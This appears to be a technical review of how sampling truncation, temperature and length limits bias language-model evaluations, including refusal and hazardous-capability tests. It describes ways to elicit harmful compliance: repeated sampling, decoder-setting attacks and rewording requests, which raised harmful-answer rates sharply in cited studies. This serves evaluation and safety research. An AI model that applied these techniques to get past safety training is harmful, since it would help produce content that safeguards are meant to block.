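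However, an answer can also reach the length limit while still coherent. La Rosa allowed 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, and even at temperature 0.7, 47% of OLMo-3's MMLU-Pro answers and 29% of Qwen3.5's reached the limit. La Rosa had a second model label a sample of 152 outputs. All eight Llama-3.1-8B outputs in the sample that hit the limit at 0.7 were coherent reasoning cut short, unlike its degenerate outputs at 1.3. For the three robust models in the sample, 21 outputs hit the limit at 1.3, of which eight were nonsense, nine were coherent but cut off, three were complete and one was badly formatted.

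A grader can obscure whether a model gave a wrong answer or produced incoherent text. GSM8K answers are numbers, and if the grader can't find the requested closing sentence, it takes the last number in the text. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so the grader records a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, the same kind of text usually counts as having no answer. An evaluator who looked only at wrong answers on GSM8K might conclude that the model had become worse at arithmetic.

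Raising the length limit is one way to tell whether an unfinished answer was coherent, because a coherent answer will usually finish if it has room. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how reliably researchers can label problems by difficulty, raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of unfinished answers from 9.6% to 3.2%, so the lower limit had caused two thirds of them. The change had little effect on which problems were selected by difficulty. The sets selected at the two limits had an overlap of 0.90 (1 means identical), about as much as the sets from two separate evaluations at the same limit (0.88).

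Some outputs run to the limit because the model is stuck in a loop, and truncation does not reliably fix these. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash hit a limit of 7,168 tokens in about 12 to 13% of its responses at temperature 0. This was partly because its responses were long, but some repeated a single character until the limit. Random draws from the tail can hardly be the cause at temperature 0. Truncation could even make such outputs worse, as in the earlier example of a loop.

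To estimate how far length limits distort pass rates, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, audited nine models on four kinds of task: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look suspicious, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with a false claim. For each model and task they multiplied two numbers:

estimated shift = share of attempts that hit the limit × difference in pass rate between those attempts and the rest

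The shift is how much the overall pass rate would change if the attempts that hit the limit had passed as often as the others. It was below 4 percentage points in 35 of the 36 combinations. In the other, Qwen3-30B-A3B hit the limit in 22.9% of its attempts on harmful requests, and the pass rate for those attempts was 44 points lower, which produced a shift of 10 points. Wang and colleagues traced this to loops in which the model kept adding accent marks to characters, and a longer limit would probably have made the loops longer.

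Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the product a conservative upper bound, because that assumes the unfinished attempts would otherwise have passed at the average rate of the finished ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, hit the limit in 11.8% of its attempts on harmful requests, and the formula gives a shift of 3.8 points. If all the failures among those attempts would have passed with a higher limit, the shift could be up to 11.8 points. The audit is still useful for screening because it shows that most of the combinations had too few unfinished attempts to cause a large shift.

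A length limit can also distort a comparison between truncation rules. A rule that produces shorter answers will score higher under a tight limit, even if the reasoning is no better. La Rosa used the same limit for every rule, which makes the comparison consistent, but the distortion is still possible for models like OLMo-3, whose answers often hit the limit.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues originally claimed that min-p improved results across benchmarks and temperatures. Their evidence included GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), human ratings, and comparisons of creative writing judged by a language model. *Turning Down the Heat* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined this evidence and concluded that min-p had shown no advantage over the usual sampling rules.

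Schaeffer and colleagues object to the benchmark results mainly because of tuning. A researcher who tries several settings of a rule and reports the best one benefits partly from luck. If all settings of all rules had the same true score, the best of ten measured scores would be about 1.5 standard errors above it on average, so a rule with ten attempts would seem better than a rule with one. In the code for the creative-writing comparisons, they found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain sampling.

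They therefore ran GSM8K again, tuning each sampling method equally. They tested nine models, each before and after instruction training, using plain sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Each truncation rule had six parameter values, and each setting ran with three random seeds. For every rule, they picked N settings at random, recorded the best score and averaged it over 150 repetitions, for N from 1 to 100. Min-p's scores were largely indistinguishable from those of the other methods.

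They also subtracted the best score of any other rule from min-p's best. This comparison is less fair to min-p because each rule contributes N settings, so its three competitors together get three times as many chances at a lucky score. The first comparison doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the min-p team replied that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer's group had copied the command from the min-p team's public notebook. When Schaeffer's group reran the sweep with the standard format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p now scored higher on two of twelve models.

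Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the original paper had left out the human ratings for plain sampling, a third of all those collected, and its authors added them to the final version. The critics then tested whether min-p beat plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five of the twelve tests were significant at the 5% level, but after correction for multiple tests, the only significant result was higher quality than plain sampling at temperature 3, where plain sampling is most likely to break down. Five is more than chance would usually produce, so the ratings are weak evidence of some benefit, but they don't support the claim that min-p was consistently better.

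Min-p's developers responded with a new human study, and Schaeffer and colleagues list several changes in its design. One change matters a good deal to what the study tested. The first study truncated before applying the temperature, and the second truncated afterward. With α = 0.05 at temperature 3, this lowers the cutoff from a twentieth of the top token's original probability to one eight-thousandth. In the critics' reading, min-p's advantages in the new study appeared mainly at settings where it scored lower than it did at others.

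The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. The equal-tuning sweep includes temperature 0, where all four rules reduce to greedy decoding, so with enough settings each rule can reach at least the greedy score. The sweep tests whether min-p's best score is higher than the other rules' best scores, which suits an evaluator whose reference is the best configuration a capable user could choose. It doesn't show how much min-p changes the score at a fixed temperature, which an evaluator needs to know if the reference is plain sampling at that temperature. La Rosa's results are compatible with both sides. The gains published for min-p at temperatures of 1.5 to 3 are real, but they recover accuracy lost at high temperature.

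Ding and colleagues' tests of Min-k are consistent with this. As La Rosa points out, the top-k, top-p and min-p scores in those tests are within a point of one another on GSM8K at temperature 1.0, and they diverge only at temperatures above 2. But similar scores don't show that each rule is close to plain sampling, since all three could raise the score by 5 points and still agree.

### How far the results carry over to hazardous tasks

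The direct comparisons were made under conditions very different from those of a serious hazardous-capability evaluation. The largest model La Rosa tested has 12 billion parameters, answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, and none of the tasks involved tools. Thinking mode was off, so the models didn't write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

In a small check with thinking mode on, La Rosa found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 25 MMLU-Pro questions fell from 56% at temperature 0.7 to 46% at 1.3 (95% interval for the drop, 2 to 20 points). With thinking off, the drop on the 50 questions was 2.7 points. The check can't show whether truncation would have prevented the loss, but it suggests that a model can be robust to higher temperature on short answers and less so on long ones.

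An effect too small to detect on short answers could be large on long ones. Suppose improbable tokens ruin 1% of a model's 400-token answers, which is much too few to detect with 50 questions. If every token carries the same risk and the model can't recover from mistakes, a 20,000-token chain of reasoning, which is 50 times as long, avoids being ruined with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A model that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would then succeed about 36% of the time, and discarding those tokens would raise its measured pass rate by 24 points. The effect would be smaller if the model could recover from mistakes, but experiments on short answers can't show how much smaller.

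Thinking mode also makes length limits harder to interpret. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), an audit of how graders assess mathematical reasoning, notes that the reasoning and the final answer share a token budget, so models often reach the limit before they state an answer and the grader marks them wrong. A grading model can also run out of tokens, and its missing verdict can count against a correct solution. An evaluator comparing sampling truncation rules on a reasoning model would need to separate these failures from wrong answers.

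Low success rates are another obstacle. In La Rosa's experiment, most models answered a large share of the questions correctly under plain sampling at ordinary temperatures, but a model might complete a dangerous task only once in 200 attempts. At that rate, plain sampling would produce no successes 47% of the time in 150 attempts, the number of answers per setting on one benchmark. A truncation rule that reduced the true rate to zero could easily go unnoticed.

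A decoder-related setting had an enormous effect on one model's cybersecurity benchmark score, although the setting was a length limit, not a truncation rule. SecEval, a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions, allows five output tokens per answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected every request because it required a limit of at least 16. The test software saved the error messages as answers, found stray letters from A to D in some of them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. Because the low score came from a fault, the difference can't be used to estimate the probable size of truncation bias on cybersecurity questions.

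Neither La Rosa's truncation comparison nor the sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues isolates the effect of truncation on a reasoning model, a coding agent or a cybersecurity task. The results do suggest that, in those settings, truncation should raise scores most where plain sampling produces broken output. They are much less useful for predicting its effect on rare successes, which a coherent model might reach only through an improbable token.

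## Refusals and other rare outputs

A model that fails a hazardous task may have refused it, may be unable to do it, or may be able to do it but rarely produce a correct answer. All three can give a pass rate of zero, and truncation affects each differently. Most available measurements concern refusal, because researchers can easily collect harmful requests and have a second model grade the replies.

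### Three reasons for failing

A refusal usually shows in the first few tokens. In the earlier case where the model refused with probability 0.995, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 both deleted the only opening that led to a solution. The same rules have the opposite effect on a model that usually complies. If it refuses with probability 0.04 and otherwise starts the task, both rules delete the refusal, so every attempt starts the task. Truncation therefore makes the more likely response to each request even more likely. It can also act later in a response, by deleting the tokens a model would use to refuse after it has begun to comply.

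Truncation makes little difference when a model lacks the required knowledge. If it knows nothing about a ten-digit key, both kept and removed tokens almost always lead to failure, so the pass rate stays close to zero under every rule. But a model that guesses blindly among four options passes a quarter of the time under plain sampling. Under greedy decoding, it either always passes or always fails a given question, though it still averages a quarter over many such questions. Ten attempts at one question under plain sampling include a correct guess 94% of the time, so repeated guessing can look like ability.

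A model can also have learned the right answer but seldom give it. Suppose it names a common but wrong reagent with probability 0.80 and the correct one with probability 0.03. Min-p at 0.05 discards the correct reagent because the cutoff is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, while top-p at 0.95 keeps it if it ranks second. To distinguish this from guessing, an evaluator can compare the correct reagent's probability with those of other wrong reagents. If five of them are also near 0.03, the model may be guessing. If they are at 0.0001 each, it has probably learned something about the correct answer.

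Developers sometimes test a version of the model that they have trained not to refuse. A failure by that version points to missing or improbable knowledge. Its results need separate reading, however, because truncation may bias them in the opposite direction. Suppose this version starts the 500-token solution from the earlier case with probability 0.99, and top-p also removes the tokens that would ruin the solution:

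| Version | Plain sampling | Top-p, P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, refuses with probability 0.995 | 0.11% | 0 |
| Trained not to refuse | 22% | 60% |

Truncation lowers one version's score and raises the other's by 38 points, so an evaluator can't measure the bias on one version and apply it to the other. The extra training may also change how well the model does once it starts answering. If so, the 22% is only a rough guide to how often the released model would succeed on the rare occasions when it doesn't refuse.

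### Ten thousand samples of one request

Angell and colleagues measured how often models comply with requests that they normally refuse. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and added no jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training). Five safety-trained models answered each request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

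| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more.

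These figures don't isolate truncation, because the sampler and the number of attempts change together. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully in 0.02% of plain samples. Greedy decoding never produces the harmful answer, whether it runs once or 10,000 times, while 10,000 plain samples produce it at least once 86% of the time. Neither change has much effect without the other. Isolating truncation would require comparing equal numbers of plain and truncated samples.

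An answer's rarity alone is not enough to predict how truncation will change its frequency. If the one-in-5,000 chance comes from a single token with probability 0.0002, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 will nearly always remove that token. If it comes from five successive tokens that each have a probability of about 0.18, min-p at 0.05 keeps all of them, and rescaling the remaining probabilities may make the answer more common. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B probably includes requests of both kinds.

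Angell and colleagues report the temperature for the five models but no top-k or top-p setting. If their software truncated by default, the 10,000 samples would have missed some harmful answers. Their importance-sampling estimates are a partial check, because they use the model's own probabilities and mostly agree with the counts from sampling. But the comparison leaves out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and default truncation would cause the largest disagreement on those requests.

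Mistakes by the judge matter more as the true rate falls. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful and the FPR is 1 in 1,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers are harmless. With 10,000 samples per request, an FPR of only 1 in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in the right-hand column of the table even if the model never complied.

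The Olmo result shows that the judge doesn't often raise false alarms at random, since it flagged none of the roughly 2.6 million answers to 82% of the requests. It could still repeatedly misjudge one particular kind of answer, which might be more common in another model's output or under another decoder setting.

Angell and colleagues also had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without changing their meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. On a subset of 100 requests, they drew 100 samples from Llama-3.1-8B for each original and for its most harmful rewrite. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. A truncation rule might therefore make harmful answers impossible for one wording and more common for another,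 so finding none for a single wording is weak evidence about how the model answers the same request worded differently.

### Refusal tests at different decoder settings

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues comes closer to isolating truncation. They repeated a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which had reported that some decoder settings make models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 decoder configurations. Some configurations varied the temperature, and others varied k in top-k or p in top-p. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

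The top-k and top-p configurations appear to have used temperature 1, since the experimenters note that top-p with P = 1 duplicates plain sampling at that temperature. They also note that top-k with k = 1 should match greedy decoding. If the temperature was 1 throughout, only the amount of truncation changed within each group, so the comparison isolates the effect of truncation on compliance with harmful requests, but not on the ability to carry out a hazardous task.

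For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average chance that a single sample succeeded stayed near 20% in every configuration except at the highest temperatures, so truncation had little effect on it. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 samples rose with temperature, k and P, so stricter truncation lowered that share.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference by looking at each request separately. As the temperature rises, many requests become less likely to succeed, but others move from almost no chance to a small one. The same shift would explain the top-k and top-p results. Suppose that under a strict truncation rule, two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. Under plain sampling, the two succeed 60% of the time and the eight succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 20% either way. But with 49 samples per request, at least one sample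 succeeds on 20% of requests under the strict rule and on more than 99% under plain sampling.

The flat average may be specific to the 13B model. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-sample rate rose more clearly with temperature.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a success rate depends on the configuration and the way successes are counted, as well as on the model. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their method of varying the decoder and 31% for a rival attack, but they took the best of 392 outputs per request for their own method and a single output for the rival. If each output has a 1% chance of success, a request will succeed at least once in 392 outputs about 98% of the time.

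Repeated sampling alone can also rival elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 samples from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0 for each of 160 unmodified requests, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. The judge may have counted some incoherent text as a success in the 83% result, since La Rosa found that even robust models scored zero on ordinary questions at temperature 2.0 under plain sampling.

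*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much refusal varies without top-p or top-k truncation. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature. Temperature 0 is greedy decoding, and the other three settings sample from the full vocabulary. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

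Changing only the seed changed the label for 13% to 24% of prompts at temperature 1.0 and for 5% to 12% at temperature 0. Greedy decoding can still vary because small numerical differences on the processors can change which token ranks first. Five greedy runs produced identical text on 73% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues occasionally saw such variation with top-k at k = 1. The judge also added some noise, giving different labels to Qwen's five greedy answers on 9 of the 154 prompts where those answers were identical.

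Larsen also measured how often one run agrees with the majority of five runs at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends a single sample for greedy evaluations and more at higher temperatures. This advice addresses noise but not bias, because greedy runs that agree with one another can all refuse a request that the model answers once in 100 plain samples.

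Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that less coherent answers may have failed to engage with the request, which would make the model look safer without making it refuse more. This explanation is plausible at least for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost the most accuracy at high temperature in La Rosa's experiment.

Larsen estimates that a typical prompt needs only two attempts to get full compliance, counting only prompts that got any during testing. This estimate leaves out most prompts that rarely succeed, because one with a compliance rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 0.2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs. The unstable prompts for Llama 3.1 8B were also often about copyright. The model complied 46% of the time on 112 copyright requests, and 89% of those requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with 22% of hacking requests. The overall instability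 rate is therefore a poor guide to instability on the most dangerous requests.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Plain counting requires many samples when successes are rare. An evaluator would need around 100 billion samples to estimate a probability of one in a billion to within about 10%. Several methods need far fewer, but they don't all estimate a probability under the same sampler.

| Method | Sampler that defines the probability | Access needed |
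|---|---|---|
| Reweighting samples from a less safe version | Temperature 1, truncation not stated | Model weights |
| Reweighting samples from a retrained version | The model's full distribution | Model weights |
| Extrapolating between two versions | Temperature 1, truncation not stated | Token scores from both versions |
| Counting successes through an API | The provider's settings and any the evaluator can change | Text only |

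Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that refuses less, then use importance weighting to estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 1,000 weighted samples per request, their estimates mostly matched counts from 10,000 ordinary samples, and they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The counts they compared against were also imprecise at such low rates. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

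As with plain runs, an evaluator could also reweight the same samples to a truncated distribution and so measure truncation bias from a single batch, although Angell and colleagues didn't do this.

Yang and colleagues estimate much rarer events. They retrain a copy of the model to make the event more common, sample from the copy and reweight the results. The retraining needs no examples of the event, only a smooth signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. They tested more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. In most of these events, one particular token appeared somewhere in a short text. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting, with training included.

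They could check such small probabilities because a single token allows a shortcut. Instead of waiting for the token to appear, they add up its probability at every step until it does:

estimate from one sample = Σₜ p(token | text before step t), over steps before the token has appeared

The average of this sum over many samples equals the probability of the event, and every sample contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. The probability being estimated depends heavily on the sampler. A token with a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps has a total probability of about one in a billion under plain sampling. Top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 or min-p at 0.05 would normally make every term in the sum zero, so the token could appear only in an unusual context that made it plausible.

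These results may not carry over to hazardous tasks. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events rarer than one in ten million. A dangerous task also has no single target token to make more likely. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step as the signal, such as a delete command when the event is an agent destroying data. But if the signal misses some routes to success, the estimate will usually be too low.

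Pernice and Aranguri avoid reweighting altogether. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses:

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score

The model is the less safe version at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The researchers measure compliance at values of α where it is common. When the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls in roughly a straight line as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

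They tested their method on harmful prompts that the original model had refused all 100 times, asking which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method sorted the prompts as well as plain counting did with up to 30 times as many samples. This reduction in samples applies to sorting prompts, not to estimating their probabilities, because a method that made every estimate ten times too high would sort them equally well. Their method also did better than importance sampling, but for that comparison they sampled directly from the less safe version, without the tuning that reduced the error for every model Angell and colleagues tried.

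Truncation would break the straight line. Suppose one token decides whether the model complies, with a probability of 0.005 in the original and 0.90 in the less safe version. Under min-p at 0.05, compliance falls to just under 5% as α reaches 0.69, then drops to zero because the token falls below the cutoff. A line fitted to measurements taken before the drop, at α steps of 0.05, predicts about 0.9% compliance for the original model. This is fairly close to the original model's 0.5% rate without truncation, but its rate with truncation is zero.

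An older method, from Wu and Hilton (2024), assumes greedy decoding. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most probable next token. Only the inputs are random, so the estimate could be zero for a token that plain sampling would draw fairly often.

An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies has to estimate the success rate by counting successes. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 attempts. The limit applies to the sampler behind the API, including any truncation the provider applies. Rewording the request may produce successes sooner, as the Grok-3 rewrites did, but the resulting success rate is for a different prompt.

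### Harmful compliance and hazardous competence

A model that stops refusing may still be unable to help. In the StrongREJECT results, Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the five models, had the highest rate of harmful answers, at 99.5% of requests. Many of the requests, such as one for help posting fake reviews of a rival bar, need no expertise.

The judge's standard is also lower than a capability test requires. Its instructions define 5 on a 1-to-5 scale as specific, detailed and correct help, while answers scored 2 to 4 may be incomplete, vague or wrong. A score of 0.75 corresponds to 4 on that scale, so an answer with serious gaps can count as harmful. One example that scored 0.75 begins by offering general information on how someone produces a fake passport. The judge is a fine-tuned version of a two-billion-parameter model and can hardly check whether an expert procedure would work.

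Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in the 160 requests they used for repeated sampling. Some were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly break the policy it was supposed to test. Llama 3 had answered a request for persuasive campaign phone scripts with a generic template that had blanks for the candidate's name and district.

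Studies of refusal show that truncation can hide or reveal a model's willingness to answer, which is only part of what a hazardous-capability evaluation measures. A capture-the-flag task requires more than a willing answer, because the model has to recover a secret string. Refusal and inability both score zero on such a task, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

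## Repeated attempts and pass@k

Truncation can raise average pass@1 (the single-attempt success rate) across a set of tasks while lowering average pass@100 (the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts), although it can't do both on any single task.

### One task keeps its order

Let s₁ and s₂ be the success probabilities of one task under two decoder settings. If s₁ is larger than s₂, then 1 − s₁ is smaller than 1 − s₂, and raising both to the power k keeps them in that order. Therefore

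1 − (1 − s₁)ᵏ > 1 − (1 − s₂)ᵏ for every k ≥ 1

On a single task, the sampling setting with the highest pass rate for one attempt also has the highest pass rate for any number of attempts. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, states this for temperature and credits the observation to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025). The proof depends only on the settings' success rates, so it also applies to truncation rules. The result extends to averages across tasks when one setting is at least as good as the others on every task.

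This weakens the usual argument for changing the sampler when k is large, which is that diversity helps more over many attempts. If one setting passes 10% of the time with the same answer and another passes 10% of the time with a thousand different answers, their pass@k is identical. On a single task, diversity helps only if it increases the total probability of passing answers. A reversal in the average therefore requires tasks that respond differently to the setting, unless the grader makes mistakes or the attempts aren't independent, for example because agents leave files behind in a shared test environment.

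### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose truncation raises the success rate on an easy task from 40% to 60%, because it removes tokens that would spoil the answer. On a hard task, it deletes the only token that leads to a solution, and the rate falls from 1% to zero. The averages over the two tasks are:

| Attempts (k) | Plain sampling | Truncated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 42.0% |
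| 5 | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| 6 | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |

The curves cross between k = 5 and k = 6. Truncation raises pass@k on the easy task by 20 points at one attempt but by less than 1 point at ten, because by then the model almost always succeeds under either setting. On the hard task, truncation lowers pass@k by 1 point at one attempt, 10 points at ten and 63 points at a hundred.

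If truncation had only halved the hard task's rate, to 0.5%, the curves would still cross, between k = 6 and k = 7. But the gap in the average, which never closes when the rate is zero, would peak at about 13 points near k = 138 and then close, because the model would eventually solve the task under either setting.

Orly and colleagues define a task's hardness as −1/ln(1 − s), where s is the single-attempt success rate. This is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success, and it is close to 1/s when s is small. They describe how an extra attempt adds most to pass@k on tasks whose hardness equals k, because much easier tasks have already been solved and much harder ones will probably remain unsolved. The gain is at least 1/e of its maximum over a roughly twentyfold range of hardness, which for k = 100 covers single-attempt success rates from about 0.16% to 3%. Ten attempts per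 task are rarely enough to distinguish such rates from zero.

### When the best temperature rises with k

The best temperature can depend on k. In the best-known example, the 2021 Codex result mentioned earlier, it rose from 0.2 for one attempt to 0.8 for a hundred. Later studies found the same pattern on other models and tasks, and Jeong derives a sufficient condition for it.

A small rise in temperature changes a task's success rate s by some amount s′ per unit of temperature. The corresponding change in average pass@k is

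slope of average pass@k = average over tasks of k × (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × s′

The factor (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ shrinks faster on easy tasks as k grows, so hard tasks gain influence relative to easy ones. Jeong's condition requires that, at every temperature, the proportional change s′/s, averaged over tasks with the same current success rate, be no larger for easy tasks than for hard ones. Raising the temperature must therefore improve success on hard tasks proportionally at least as much as on easy ones, or reduce it proportionally no more.

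If the condition holds and a given increase in temperature raises average pass@k at one value of k, the same increase does not lower it at any larger value. If each curve of average pass@k against temperature also has a single peak, the best temperature never falls as k increases.

Jeong uses two equally large groups of tasks to show how the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. At temperature t, between 0 and 1, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.30t on an easy task and 0.25 + 0.15t on a hard one. The temperature with the highest average pass@k is 0 for one or two attempts, about 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. As the number of attempts grows, it approaches 0.78, where both groups have the same success rate.

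In Jeong's counterexample, the easy group contains only a fifth of the tasks. Its success rate at temperature t is 0.70 − 0.60t, and the other group's is 0.20 + 0.60t. For one attempt, the best temperature is 1, because four fifths of the tasks benefit from a higher temperature. But at that temperature the easy group passes only 10% of the time and the other group 80%. As k grows, the best temperature depends more on the group that now fails more often, so it falls to 0.72 at three attempts and towards 0.42 in the limit.

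Jeong's paper is purely theoretical, but Orly and colleagues measured how the best temperature varies with question difficulty. They set aside questions whose best temperature was near zero. Among the remaining coding questions, the best temperature tended to rise slightly with difficulty for all four models. On mathematics questions, it rose for three models and fell for Qwen3-8B, from about 1.14 on the easier questions to 0.99 on the hardest. They also excluded questions with a success rate below one in a thousand at every temperature, so their results provide little evidence about rarer successes.

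### What carries over to truncation

The fixed-task result carries over unchanged, but the theorem about slopes doesn't, because it applies only when success rates change smoothly with the sampling setting. As a min-p or top-p cutoff moves, a task's success rate stays constant until some token enters or leaves a kept set, and then it jumps. Top-k takes only whole-number values. A task with a truncated success rate of zero also has a slope of zero, so it contributes nothing to the calculation, even if a slightly looser cutoff would make it solvable.

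A comparison of two fixed settings doesn't need slopes. Let f be a task's failure rate under plain sampling and g its failure rate under truncation. Truncation's advantage in pass@k on that task is

fᵏ − gᵏ = k × ∫ uᵏ⁻¹ du, from u = g to u = f

Suppose that, for some number c, both failure rates are at most c on every task that truncation helps and at least c on every task it hurts. Dividing the average advantage by k × cᵏ⁻¹ doesn't change its sign, and it turns the integrand into (u/c)ᵏ⁻¹. As k grows, this integrand never increases on the helped tasks and never decreases on the hurt ones. So once plain sampling is ahead on average, it stays ahead at every larger k. The two-task example meets the condition, because the easy task fails 60% of the time with plain sampling and 40% with truncation, while the hard task fails 99% and 100% of the time.

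The reverse can happen when truncation helps hard tasks and hurts easy ones. If it raises a hard task from 1% to 5% by removing tokens that would make a long solution fail, and lowers an easy one from 60% to 50%, average pass@1 falls from 30.5% to 27.5%, but average pass@10 rises from 54.8% to 70.0%. So an evaluator can't assume that truncation always understates success over many attempts.

An evaluator could also divide the attempts between two settings. Jeong gives an exact test, which also needs no slopes, for whether some division beats using either setting alone. In the original two-task example, mixing does better than either setting alone only at k = 5 and k = 6. At six attempts, the best division is four plain and two truncated, which gives 50.9%, compared with 50.6% for all plain and 49.8% for all truncated. Orly and colleagues likewise found that mixing temperatures usually adds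 little to a single temperature chosen for the right k.

### A measured reversal with min-p

Orly and colleagues also varied min-p at a fixed temperature and measured pass@K up to several hundred attempts, which makes theirs an unusually direct test of truncation with repeated sampling. They used Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what people in a story believe about one another's beliefs. From its 1,200 questions they kept the 648 that Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, found hard, meaning that even the best min-p value gave a pass rate below 30%. They drew 500 answers per question at temperature 1.5 for each of ten min-p values. Multiplying their published ratios by the pass rate of their baseline gives these averages:

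| Min-p | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 384 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 6.6% | 57.2% | 87.4% | 98.7% |
| 0.001 | 9.4% | 68.2% | 92.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 68.1% | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.4% | 59.3% | 80.2% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 51.0% | 68.9% | 76.4% |

Min-p with a cutoff of 0.1 beats plain sampling at one attempt but trails it by 9 points at 384. With a cutoff of 0.2, it is slightly ahead at one attempt and 22 points behind at 384. A cutoff of 0.001 is ahead at all four attempt counts, though by less than a point at 384. The best cutoff falls from 0.01 for up to six attempts to 0.001 for 24 or more.

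Min-p is applied after temperature here, so a min-p of 0.1 at temperature 1.5 removes tokens that would be less than about 3% as probable as the top token at temperature 1. This cutoff is looser than the common setting of 0.05 at temperature 1. But the higher temperature makes improbable tokens more frequent, so truncation can probably raise the single-attempt pass rate more than it would at temperature 1.

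The cutoff affected questions differently, which is necessary for a reversal. Pass rates on harder questions tended to peak at smaller cutoffs, a trend much stronger than sampling noise alone would produce. At a min-p of 0.7, 576 of the 648 questions had no correct answer in 500 samples, yet 24 had their highest pass rate at that value.

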